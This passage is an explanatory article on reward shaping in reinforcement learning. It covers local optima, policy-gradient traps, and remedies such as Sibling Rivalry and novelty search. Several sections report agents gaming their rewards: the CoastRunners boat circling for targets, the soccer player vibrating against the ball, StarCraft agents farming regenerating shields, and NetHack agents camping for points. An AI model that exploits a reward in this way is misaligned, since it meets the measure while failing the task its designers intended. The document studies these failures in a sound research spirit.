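The simulated soccer player mentioned earlier is a second case. Its designers added a reward for getting the ball because a player can't score without it, but the player kept touching the ball and never tried to score. Ng and colleagues recounted this case in 1999 and traced such "bugs" to shaping terms that are not potential-based.

The designers rewarded contact with the ball because they wanted players to keep possession. A player that dribbles up the field gains possession only once, however long the run lasts, while one that vibrates against the ball regains contact every few moments. This loop can be as short as two steps, and it takes much less skill than riding the bicycle in a circle, so an untrained player is likely to find it early.

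Parr attributes the behaviour to the accumulated reward for touching the ball, which he says eclipses the reward for scoring. That would make the behaviour a wrong optimum, but whether it is one depends on the size of the rewards, and he gives no figures. Suppose a goal earns 1, each touch earns 0.01 and play continues after a goal. A player that touches the ball every second step earns 0.005 per step. One that scores every 1,000 steps earns 0.001 per step from its goals, and one that scores every 100 steps earns 0.01. A beginner would then earn more by vibrating and an expert would earn more by shooting. Vibrating is a local optimum in this case, because a beginner that began practising shooting would lose reward until it became good enough. If each touch earned 0.05, vibrating would earn 0.025 per step, and even the expert would earn more by vibrating.

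This is also why Parr calls the two rewards hard to balance. The designer has to guess how often a trained player will score before there is one to measure. Parr does not report what the designers changed. His general remedy is the zero-sum rule for loops, under which a player that lost the ball would receive a penalty equal to its reward for reaching it.

### The boat that never finished the race

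The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course.

The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

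OpenAI's researchers trained the agent on the game's own score, which already included the reward for hitting targets, and assumed it would reflect the informal goal of finishing. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a "shaping reward" given to the agent, which obscures the fact that they came from the game. The mechanism is the same as in the other two cases, because the score rewards an intermediate step that the agent can repeat. The game's designers presumably put the targets along the route to make the race more interesting for people who already wanted to win it, but the agent had no reason to finish apart from the score.

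*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, reports that researchers who trained agents on video games at the time conventionally used the in-game score as the reward. It also points out that the score alone did not cause the circling. If the targets had stayed down once hit, or the course had had no lagoon, the agent would probably not have learned to circle forever. Whether a loop gives a positive total reward depends on what the environment lets the agent repeat, so a designer can't find the fault by reading the reward function alone.

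Of the three cases, the boat race is the strongest evidence of a wrong optimum, because OpenAI states that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. If that is right, no amount of extra exploration would have led the agent to prefer a normal race. It might have found a better strategy, such as circling for most of the game and then finishing, but that would not be a normal race either. The 20 percent figure alone would not show that the optimum was wrong, since the human players may have been trying to win the race instead of maximising their score.

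The post does not report a fix, but it suggests having the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback on whole episodes, or training on many similar games so that the agent picks up a "common sense" idea of what a race is for. It adds that these methods may have shortcomings too. For example, an idea of reward carried over from other games could be wrong for this one.

### Later versions of the same trap

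Leike, Martic and colleagues turned the boat race into a small test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of grid environments in which the agent trains on a visible reward while a hidden measure records how well it does what the designers want. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each step gives a reward of −1 and each arrow tile on the track gives +3. Stepping on and off one tile earns a net reward of 1 per round trip, as in the bicycle example, and makes no progress in the race. Agents trained on this reward alone learn to do this, even with a discount factor of 0.9 and a limit of 200 steps. At 0.9, the bicycle beside its goal would have finished at once because finishing earned 100, but the boat is rewarded only for the tiles, so discounting gives it no reason to stop.

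Leike and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, on their environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did poorly on the hidden measure in environments where it differs from the visible reward. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither algorithm can detect that the visible reward is wrong.

Dharna and colleagues also report a case where the designers added the reward themselves. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test of teamwork in which each agent controls one unit in a battle, agents earned reward for damaging enemy units because the designers reasonably expected damage to lead to victory. But units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that grow back. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the project, recalls that the agents avoided destroying these units, let their shields recover and damaged them again.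 The developers later patched the exploit. Samvelyan says that this cycle maximised the agents' reward, which would make it a wrong optimum, though the account includes no scores for the two ways of fighting.

In NetHack, a dungeon game, players win by fetching an amulet from the bottom and carrying it back to the surface. Winning is so rare that developers commonly train agents on the game score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents "camped" on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of going deeper. They had found a repeatable source of points, but this case is harder to classify because nobody could compare their scores with those of a trained agent that won. A stronger player might well earn more by going down, in which case camping was only a local optimum.

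### Paying for each step only once

Some designers avoid loops by limiting how often the agent can collect a bonus. *ELLA* gives a bonus for completing a relevant smaller task, but only once per episode for each low-level instruction, so repeating the task earns no further bonus. It cites the 1998 bicycle example as the reason for this limit.

*Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) uses a similar rule for agents that navigate networks of street-level photographs. An agent has arrived when it is within 100 metres of the goal, but it starts to receive early rewards at 200 metres. These rise as it approaches, so reaching a photograph 150 metres from the goal gives half the reward for arriving. If the photographs were 10 metres apart on a straight approach, the early rewards would add up to 4.5 times the reward for arriving. An agent that could collect them repeatedly could gain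 more by wandering just outside the 100-metre line than by arriving. The designers therefore rewarded each photograph only once, and only when the agent was getting closer.

Because the number of intermediate rewards is finite, an agent can't keep collecting them forever by looping, and eventually only the reward for reaching the goal is left. But the rule makes the reward depend on where the agent has already been, so an agent with no memory of its route can't tell which rewards are still available. The rule also doesn't ensure that the most direct route brings the most reward. In the city task, an agent could still collect slightly more by taking a longer path, because it passes more photographs. The reported results for that task count only the rewards for reaching the goal, which makes experiments with and without shaping easier to compare.

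## How learning stops short of a goal that would pay more

Giving each bonus only once removes the loops, and reaching the goal may then earn more reward than anything else the agent could do. But the agent has to learn this from its own attempts. If its early attempts at the goal earn less than some modest alternative, it may stop pursuing the goal before it gets good enough at reaching it to earn more.

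### A wall and a detour

Suppose an agent has to reach a point on the far side of a wall. At the end of the episode, it receives a reward of 1 if it has arrived, and otherwise the negative of its remaining distance in metres. If it walks straight ahead and stops at the wall, it is 2 metres short and receives −2. Going around the wall takes five correct moves in a row and at first leads away from the goal. If the agent gets any of these moves wrong, it ends up 4 metres away and receives −4.

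Under this reward, the best policy is to complete the detour, which earns 3 more than stopping at the wall. But attempting a detour that succeeds with probability p earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is more than the −2 for stopping only if p is above 0.4. The detour takes five moves, so the agent must get each one right with a probability above about 0.83. An agent early in training that gets each move right half the time completes one detour in 32 and averages −3.84.

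Suppose the untrained agent sets out on the detour in half of its episodes, so that its average return is −2.92. Stopping at the wall gives a return 0.92 above this average, so a policy gradient method makes it more likely. Completing the detour gives a return 3.92 above the average, so the agent learns from that too, but it happens only once in 64 episodes. If the policy has a separate adjustable probability for each move, the push towards stopping at the wall is about twelve times as strong as the push towards any one correct move of the detour.

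The less often the agent sets out, the less practice it gets. Even if it learned from exact averages instead of sampled episodes, by the time it set out in one episode in 100, its accuracy on each move would have risen only from 50% to about 58%. A detour would still fail more than nine times in ten. The rare practice would eventually be enough, but attempts would first fall to about one in 26,000 episodes. Most training runs would end, or the designer would give up, well before that.

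A reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else would not create this trap. Stopping at the wall and failing on the detour would both earn 0, so trying the detour would never lower the agent's reward. The agent would need about 64 episodes to succeed for the first time, and nothing would teach it to avoid the detour before then. Here the distance reward makes the task harder than no shaping would. With a much longer detour, though, a first success by luck would take far too long, which is why the designer wanted a distance reward.

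### Why the policy keeps concentrating

The same thing can happen in a single choice among three actions. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) studies a policy that keeps a score for each action and turns the scores into probabilities. Under the ordinary policy gradient, an action's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. The score of a good action therefore rises slowly if the agent rarely takes it.

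In their example the actions pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts out taking the worst one 94% of the time. Its average reward is 0.149, which gives these rates:

| | Best action | Middling action | Worst action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Starting probability | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Advantage | 0.851 | 0.751 | −0.049 |
| Rate of change of score | 0.0085 | 0.0376 | −0.0461 |

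The best action has the largest advantage, but the middling action's score rises more than four times as fast because the agent takes it five times as often. The agent soon takes the middling action almost every time. In Mei and Osband's simulation, the agent then needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from that action.

Even when the agent usually takes the middling action, the worst action can hold the average reward down enough to keep the best action from catching up. If the agent takes the middling action 98% of the time and each of the others 1%, its average reward is 0.893. The middling action's reward is slightly higher than that, and because the agent takes it so often, its score rises about six times as fast as the best action's. Mei and Osband call this *self-trapping*. With these rewards, a policy that has settled on the middling action favours the best one only if it takes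 the best one at least four times as often as the worst.

This policy is not at a local optimum, because shifting a little probability from the middling action to the best one would raise its average reward. Earlier proofs show that the method eventually finds the best action if it has exact gradients, but this can take exponentially long. With sampled gradients, the agent may go for long stretches without trying the best action. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes the amount of experience that the usual method needs to escape as "frustratingly large". When the amount of training is fixed, learning this slowly has much the same result as being stuck.

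Mei and Osband's remedy changes the learning rule, not the reward. They weight each term of the update by the action's advantage multiplied by how surprising the action was, so a rare success counts for much more than a rare failure. From the same starting point, their method escaped far faster than the ordinary method. They prove that a limiting version, which drops all below-average actions, reaches the best policy when every state has its own scores. They also construct a case in which their method settles on a worse policy because states share parameters, as they do in a neural network. In a test with a real network, it still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary method.

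### The same pit, for two reasons

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) shows how easily an observer can mistake a failure to learn for a faulty optimum. It presents a teaching tool in which a Q-learning agent crosses a five-by-five grid. The goal is eight moves from the start and gives a reward of 10, while each step carries a penalty of 0.1. The grid also has two pits that end the episode, the nearer of which is four moves from the start. Students can edit the rewards, and an obvious change to try is giving the pits a positive reward.

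With a pit reward of 5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten runs, even though the goal was the better choice. With the discount factor of 0.95, heading for the goal is worth 6.38 from the start, compared with about 4.0 for heading for a pit. The agent took a random action 30% of the time, but every training episode still ended in a pit before the agent could find out what the goal was worth.

With a pit reward of 20, the agent again went to a pit in all ten runs, but this time that was the best policy. The best policy switches from the goal to a pit at a pit reward of 7.774, so more exploration could help only below that figure. Jueng admits to having first mistaken the agent's behavior at a pit reward of 5 for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a reward while failing the task.

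Jueng could settle the matter by computing the best policy exactly, which is easy with 25 squares but impossible in most tasks people care about. Q-learning has no policy gradient, so the example also shows that switching to a different family of algorithms is not guaranteed to avoid the trap.

### What makes a local optimum deep

A local optimum is deep if the agent can leave it only by first accepting a large or prolonged loss of reward. In the detour example, the agent should attempt the detour once its chance of success exceeds (W − F)/(G − F), where W is the reward at the wall, F is the reward for failing and G is the reward for reaching the goal.

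A worse failure raises this threshold. If a failed detour left the agent 10 metres from the goal instead of 4, it would have to succeed 73% of the time, which requires about 94% accuracy on each move. A larger goal reward lowers the threshold, but for a beginner that succeeds once in 32 attempts, the reward would have to exceed 60 to make trying the detour better than stopping at the wall.

The length of the detour matters even if the rewards stay the same. If the detour took 20 moves, the agent would need more than 95% accuracy on each move, and a beginner would complete one attempt in a million.

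DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, explain why policy gradients handle long crossings so badly. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the policy. If the change gives a new move a probability of 0.001 at each step, a path that uses the new move at two particular steps has a probability of at most one in a million. As the change shrinks toward zero, such paths drop out of the calculation, so the gradient reflects only what happens when the agent makes one new move and then returns to its old policy. In the detour example, the agent takes one step away from the wall and then fails.

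Their illustration has two states, left and right. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per step, staying on the right carries none, and crossing in either direction carries a penalty of 2. The agent cannot tell the states apart, so its policy is a single number, the probability of choosing "right". With a discount factor of 0.8, an agent that starts on the left receives a total penalty of 5 if it always chooses "left" and 2 if it always chooses "right". But if an agent that always goes left tries "right" once, it is penalised for crossing and again for coming back, which brings the total to 6.8. It would have to choose "right" four times in a row before the total fell below 5. The gradient therefore keeps it on the left. According to DeWeese and Qu, the gradient favours "right" only once the agent already chooses it about 32% of the time.

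They propose a gradient that tests a new choice over several steps before returning to the old policy, and they prove that the result gets exponentially closer to the best fixed policy as the number of steps grows. An agent that could tell the two states apart and sometimes started on the right would not need this gradient, because it would learn that staying there carries no penalty, and crossing would then look worthwhile. The agent at the wall knows where it is but never starts beyond the wall, and DeWeese and Qu show that poor coverage of starting states can also create such traps.

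The third influence is how much the policy still explores, which changes during training. An agent that makes each move of the detour half the time completes it once in 32 attempts. After training has cut each of those probabilities to 1%, the agent completes it once in ten billion attempts. The local optimum is now far harder to leave even though the reward hasn't changed, so an intervention that would have worked early in training may do nothing later.

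### Distance rewards in practice

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tested distance rewards on five tasks. In most of them, the agent received one reward at the end of the episode, as in the detour example. The reward was 1 if the agent succeeded and minus its remaining distance to the goal if it did not. This keeps success as the best outcome but lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, for reasons a later section explains.

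In the simplest task, the agent had five steps to reach a point on a warped circular track. The straight-line distance to that point had a second low spot elsewhere on the track, and the agent learned to stop there. When Trott and colleagues added a handmade bonus for staying away from the low spot, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal, but this fix only works if the designer already knows where the trap is.

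The second task was a maze ten units wide, in which exactly one path connected any two squares. The agent had 50 steps to reach the goal, and could see its own position and the goal's but not the walls. Trott and colleagues trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient method. In all five runs it learned to use a corridor along the top of the maze and never reached the goal. A standard bonus for keeping the policy random early in training did not prevent this.

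In the third task, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to walk around a U-shaped maze. One policy chose a nearby target every 20 steps, and another moved the legs. The wall between the two arms of the U had the same effect as the wall in the detour example, and the agent again never succeeded with the distance reward.

For comparison, Trott and colleagues tried two methods in which the only reward from the task is for success. A curiosity method also rewards the agent for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Hindsight experience replay treats each failed run as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up, so the agent can learn how to reach places in general. Neither method uses the misleading distance reward, but both found the goal in only some runs.

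| Task | Distance reward | Curiosity | Hindsight replay | Sibling Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 0 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Ant maze | 0 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5, with poor performance | 5 of 5 |
| Pixel grid (5 runs) | No progress | Failed | Learned quickly | Learned |
| Minecraft | Stopped placing blocks | Not tested | Not tested | Learned |

The last column is Trott and colleagues' own method, which comes after a closer look at the pixel grid and Minecraft.

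### A trap without a detour

The pixel grid is the most surprising of the five tasks because it has no wall to go around. The agent moves over a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and has to reproduce a target pattern by toggling the right ones. Its distance from the goal is the number of wrong pixels. An agent could reach the goal by toggling only wrong pixels, which would reduce this distance with every toggle.

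An untrained agent toggles pixels mostly at random, and most pixels should stay off. If the target has 20 lit pixels out of 169, for instance, a random first toggle is right about 12% of the time. A right toggle reduces the distance by 1 and a wrong one increases it by 1, so the average reward for toggling is about −0.76. The agent quickly learned not to toggle at all, before it could learn where toggling helps. Once it stopped, it no longer got the experience that would have corrected this behavior.

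The same thing happened in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The agent had to copy a small structure in a building area, and its distance from the goal was the number of cells that differed from the target. The largest target structures had 34 blocks in an area of 363 cells, so a block placed at random was usually a mistake. The agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Trott and colleagues do not say how many runs this result is based on, and they describe the Minecraft work as a demonstration of scale, not a detailed comparison.

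These two cases show another way that crossing to the goal can lower reward. The path can improve at every step for a skilled agent, yet a beginner can lose reward on it through the mistakes it makes while learning. A designer who checks only that the distance falls steadily along the correct route would miss this. DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, did gradually learn the pixel task. It keeps taking some random actions however little reward they bring, but Trott and colleagues also had to give it the distance reward at every step, so exploration may not fully explain its success.

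### Pairing runs to avoid the trap

Trott and colleagues' remedy, *Sibling Rivalry*, uses the agent's own behaviour to locate the trap. The agent makes two runs with the same policy, starting point and goal. Each run that reaches the goal receives a reward of 1. A run that fails receives the distance between the two runs' endpoints minus the distance from its own endpoint to the goal, capped at 0. The agent is therefore rewarded for ending a run closer to the goal and farther from where the other run ended.

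Suppose one run ends at the wall, 2 metres from the goal. If the other run also stops there, it earns −2 as before. If it fails on the detour, 4 metres from the goal and 3 metres from where the first run ended, it earns −4 + 3 = −1. A failed detour now earns more than stopping at the wall again, so the reward no longer discourages the agent from trying the detour.

The run that stopped at the wall would earn even more from this pair, since its reward of −2 + 3 is capped at 0. Learning from it would reinforce stopping at the wall, which the method is supposed to prevent. Sibling Rivalry therefore always includes the farther run in the update, but includes the closer run only if it reached the goal or ended within a set distance of its sibling. Once the agent succeeds in every run, all the rewards are 1 and the extra terms no longer affect them.

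This worked in all five runs of both mazes, but the set distance, called ε, has to be chosen carefully. Trott and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10 in the point maze. When ε was too low, the method threw away too many of the better runs, and the agent spread out without making much progress towards the goal. When ε was too high, the agent went back to the corridor at the top. With values in between, it solved the maze. In the pixel task, they got the best results by always including both runs.

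They also compared straight corridors with U-shaped hallways of increasing length. The corridors were easy at every length, and the longest one was solvable at every setting of ε they tried. The U-shaped hallways became harder as they grew. In the longest, nearly every position on the way round was farther from the goal than the dead end where the agent would naturally stop. Sibling Rivalry could still do fairly well there, but only with a carefully chosen ε, and the range of good values shrank as the hallway grew. So the method needs the most tuning just where the local optimum is deepest. (Curiosity and hindsight replay failed in the longest versions of both layouts.)

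It also needs complete episodes and a goal that the designer can express as a distance. The siblings did not need to start from the same position. When they started from different random positions, the agent learned the pixel task about as well and the point maze faster.

### Ignoring the goal

A more radical response is to drop the distance reward during the search and reward the agent only for doing something new. Lehman and Stanley call this *novelty search* in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (2008). They used an evolutionary method that keeps a population of neural networks, copies the ones that score best and randomly changes the copies. Each network steered a simulated robot through a maze with dead ends that led close to the goal.

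In the conventional version, a network scored better the closer its robot finished to the goal. In novelty search, it scored better the farther its robot finished from where other robots had ended up, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries. Once several robots have run into the same dead end, finishing there scores poorly. A network whose robot gets a short way along a new route scores well and becomes a starting point for the next changes, even if the robot finishes farther from the goal.

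Lehman and Stanley reported that on harder mazes the conventional search, which was guided by distance, almost always failed and novelty search almost always succeeded. A later, larger version of the experiment gave each method 40 runs. On a moderately deceptive maze both succeeded every time, though the distance-guided search took about three times as many trials. On a harder maze, the distance-guided search succeeded in 3 runs, novelty search in 39, and choosing networks at random in 4, so the distance score was no better there than random choice.

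The maze's outer walls helped novelty search a great deal by limiting where robots could finish. When the experimenters removed two of the walls, robots could keep earning novelty by wandering into empty space in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for the distance score. Novelty is a good substitute for a misleading distance reward when most of the new things an agent can do are relevant to the task. Sibling Rivalry is a compromise, since it still rewards closeness to the goal and rewards each run for differing from only one other run.

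### When a wrong reward helps

All these remedies keep the reward for an intermediate state in some form. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens if the designer rewards a middling result less than it deserves. It studies language model training in which a model produces a whole answer and receives a single reward for it. The paper classifies differences between the true reward and the proxy reward by their effect on learning.

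A familiar harmful error is to reward a bad answer more than the best one, which invites reward hacking. Shang and colleagues describe a less obvious error, in which learning can stall around a bad answer that starts out more likely than the best one. This can happen when the proxy rewards the bad answer more than the policy's initial average but less than the best answer. The best answer still earns the most, so the optimum is correct and the stall is not reward hacking. Stopping at the wall fits this description because its −2 lies between the initial average of −2.92 and the goal's 1, although the proof covers only single choices, not sequences of moves.

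Other reward errors do little damage. A wrong reward generally does not draw the policy towards an answer if it is still below the initial average reward, and it has little effect on training if the model almost never gives that answer.

Some errors in the proxy reward help learning. If a middling answer starts out more likely than the best one, and the proxy wrongly gives it the lowest possible reward, the policy does not concentrate on it and can move straight to the best answer. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a reward of 1, a middling one 0.8 and all the others −1. Trained on these true rewards, the policy concentrated on the middling answer and stagnated. When they cut that answer's reward to −1, the policy went directly to the best answer. The less likely the best answer was at the start, the more time the error saved.

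Their main theorem proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough, but mostly because both training times grow as that answer gets rarer. If p is the initial probability of the best answer, training on the true reward takes at least a constant times p^(−14/13), while training with the helpful error takes at most another constant times 1/p. Making the best answer a thousand times rarer multiplies the lower bound by about 1,700 and the upper bound by 1,000. The actual delay may be longer than the theorem guarantees.

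The theorem also assumes exact gradients and answers that share no features, so learning about one answer has no direct effect on the score of another. If the middling answer resembles the best one, learning it can also help the policy learn the best one, and when the two are extremely similar, the middling reward may even be necessary. If the two are opposed, the delay gets worse, and the policy may never reach the best answer. More generally, partial progress is probably worth rewarding if it teaches the agent something about finishing the task.

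Shang and colleagues tested partial rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt included two extra instructions, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the model followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the model initially followed both about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models gave similar results.

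However, the all-or-nothing reward was unreliable. In the setting where it did better, it taught the model both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Success depended on the model happening to produce enough fully correct answers early on. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed, even though one instruction had started out much easier. The starting probabilities are therefore a useful warning sign, but they don't reliably predict the outcome.

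A designer can change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite work on models that at first almost never produce a fully correct answer. Those models did better when they started on partial credit and later switched to an all-or-nothing reward than when they trained on the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

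## Staged rewards in robotics and games

Designers are most tempted to give partial credit when a task breaks into stages. To put one brick on another, a robot arm has to reach the first brick, grip it, lift it, carry it over and set it down. An arm that moves at random will almost never do all of this. Designers therefore often use a *staged reward*, which gives some reward for each stage and the most for finishing the task. Some staged rewards have taught agents tasks that they could not learn from a reward for success alone, but others have produced arms that hold on to the brick instead of placing it.

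### Stacking one brick on another

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one. The arm learned with an extended version of DDPG, a relative of Q-learning that suits continuous movements. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Under the full reward, the arm earns more on each step the further it has got:

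| Stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Moving the fingers towards the first brick | Rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers at the brick | 0.125 |
| Brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying the brick towards the second one | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

With a reward for stacking alone, the arm made no progress. When Popov and colleagues added the 0.25 reward for lifting, it learned to lift the brick, but slowly. Adding the 0.125 reward for reaching the brick made it learn to lift much sooner, but it still did not stack the bricks. The arm learned the whole task only with the full version, which included gradual rewards for approaching and carrying. Learning took fewer than 10 million steps, or under ten hours on 16 robots. The trained arms stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions.

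Holding the brick earns 0.25 per step and a finished stack earns 1, so the arm that stopped at lifting had settled on a suboptimal policy. It was probably in the same kind of trap as the agent in the detour example. Suppose an arm drops the brick while trying to stack it and then stays beside it, earning 0.125 per step for the rest of the episode. Trying to stack is then worthwhile only if it works more than one time in seven, and an arm that has only just learned to lift will let go in the wrong place nearly every time.

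The reward for carrying strengthens this trap in one way and weakens it in another. An arm holding the brick next to its destination earns almost 0.5 per step, so it has more to lose by letting go, and an attempt must succeed about three times in seven to be worthwhile. But carrying also brings the brick to the only place where letting go might work, and in this task that benefit evidently outweighed the larger potential loss.

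Popov and colleagues also describe three failures they ran into while designing the reward. In one, the arm learned to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. A reward for lifting is the same whichever grip the arm uses, although only some grips allow the next stage.

In another case, the arm would not stack because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The designers had put the stages in the right order but left a gap between them. A skilled agent would lose little during that gap, since a stack earns 1 on every remaining step. An unskilled agent that often fails after letting go would usually lose the grasping reward without earning the stacking reward.

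In the third case, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues explain that they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick. Flipping presumably raised that point far enough to count as a lift. Lifting does lead to stacking, but the designers had measured it badly.

Each of these failures came from a component that the designers had added to help. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states more generally that every extra shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. But the arm needed several components to learn the task at all, so the designers could not easily avoid the risk by leaving them out.

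### The arm that learned not to touch the box

A reward for closeness can also fail completely. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a target, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target out of the arm's reach, and picking up a box and holding it at a point in the air. Their standard reward was −1 on every step when the object was more than a set distance from the target, and 0 otherwise.

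Their method, hindsight replay, stores a failed attempt a second time with the object's final position as the goal. Trott and colleagues later used it for comparison.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the success-only reward with several based on the object's distance from the target. They trained agents on each kind of reward with and without relabelling:

| Reward | Without relabelling | With relabelling |
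|---|---|---|
| Success only | Solved none of the three tasks | Solved all three almost perfectly |
| Distance to target | Solved none | Solved none |

The success-only reward did better than the distance rewards only when combined with relabelling. On its own it also failed, as it did for Popov and colleagues. The distance rewards failed even with relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried rewards based on the distance, its square, and the change in distance on each step. They also rescaled the rewards, capped large distances and added a term that encouraged the gripper to approach the object, but none of these variations led to success.

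Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. One is that the distance reward differs greatly from the condition for success, which is that the object ends up within a certain radius of the target (7 cm for the box). Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 cm away, while another puts it exactly on target half the time and misses by 12 cm otherwise. The average squared distance is 64 cm² for the first and 72 cm² for the second, so the distance reward is better for the first policy, and the agent can learn it even though it never succeeds.

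The other reason is that a distance reward penalises clumsy attempts, such as moving the box the wrong way, and so discourages exploration. In some of the experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box. This may be because a random nudge increases the squared distance to the target on average, however far away the box is. For example, if the box is 10 cm from the target and the arm knocks it 5 cm in a random direction, the average squared distance rises from 100 to 125 cm². With the success-only reward, the arm usually gets −1 on every step if it leaves the box alone, so nudging the box doesn't lower the reward.

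This second account describes a local optimum, like the one where the agent in the pixel grid stopped toggling pixels. Andrychowicz and colleagues saw the behaviour it predicts, but they did not test which account mattered more, and both could be right.

The reward for stacking bricks also included distances, but it worked, probably because of how it used them. Popov and colleagues counted the distance between the bricks only while the arm was holding one, and no component fell below zero, so an arm that knocked the loose brick the wrong way received no direct penalty. Andrychowicz and colleagues note that successful rewards for difficult manipulation tasks tended to be more complicated than theirs, and they cite the brick-stacking reward as an example. They conclude that simple shaping with no knowledge of the particular task does not work well, and that designing a good shaped reward may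 take nearly as much knowledge as programming the behaviour directly.

Later methods such as *GCHR* (2025) still build on relabelling. But relabelling needs a task in which the designer can treat the states an agent reaches as goals. It also still relies on luck. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that if the real goal is too far from the starting point, random exploration rarely reaches it and the agent has only failures to learn from.

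### Dota 2: heavy shaping that worked

A strong case for shaping comes from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the ancient, a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 moves for each hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained agents, called OpenAI Five, by having them play against themselves. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

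OpenAI rewarded far more than winning. The list below covers only part of the reward:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 to each hero on the team |
| Reducing the enemy ancient's health from full to zero | 5 to each hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 to each hero on the team |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 to each hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit |
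| Gaining experience | 0.002 per unit |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, on top of the gold and experience gained |

The designers penalized kills to offset part of the large reward that agents already receive for the gold and experience a kill brings.

Team members who knew the game chose the reward weights at the start of the project. In *Dota Reward Function*, dfarhi (2018) reports that the team had since tweaked them only "a handful of times". Berner and colleagues likewise report that their first choice of what to reward worked fairly well.

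Under the reward weights in the table, a lead of about 1,700 gold per hero is worth as much as winning, so a team might earn more reward by collecting gold than by finishing the game. Several other rules made this less likely, although OpenAI gives other reasons for some of them.

For many signals, OpenAI based a hero's reward on the change in its score from one moment to the next, as dfarhi explains. A hero that loses health and then heals regains only the reward it lost, so it gains nothing by repeating the cycle. Gold is an exception because spending it does not reduce the score. Berner and colleagues say that they modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but that its guarantees do not apply.

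OpenAI also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's reward to prevent the agents from finding situations in which both teams gain (OpenAI, 2018). Without this subtraction, two copies of the same policy could learn to collect gold without fighting each other.

Finally, OpenAI shrank every reward by 40% for each ten minutes of play, except the one for winning or losing. OpenAI said this was to stop the late game, when heroes are powerful and rewards are large, from dominating what the agents learned. The rule also makes delaying a win less attractive, because by minute 45 a unit of gold is worth a tenth of what it was at the start, while the reward for winning has not changed.

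### What happened when only winning counted

OpenAI twice trained agents using only wins and losses as the reward. The first test used an earlier version of the game with one hero on each side. The agent learned about ten times more slowly and levelled off for a while midway through training. It reached a semi-professional level, scoring 70 on the TrueSkill rating system, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best agent in that version.

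The second test used full teams but much less training than OpenAI Five received. Berner and colleagues were surprised to find that the win-only agents consistently beat a program with hand-written rules. The agents reached a TrueSkill of 155, compared with about 100 for the program and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions. They learned much more slowly than agents with the shaped reward and played the early game less well, but they coordinated fights near the end. OpenAI also set their discount factor to a horizon of an hour instead of the usual three minutes.

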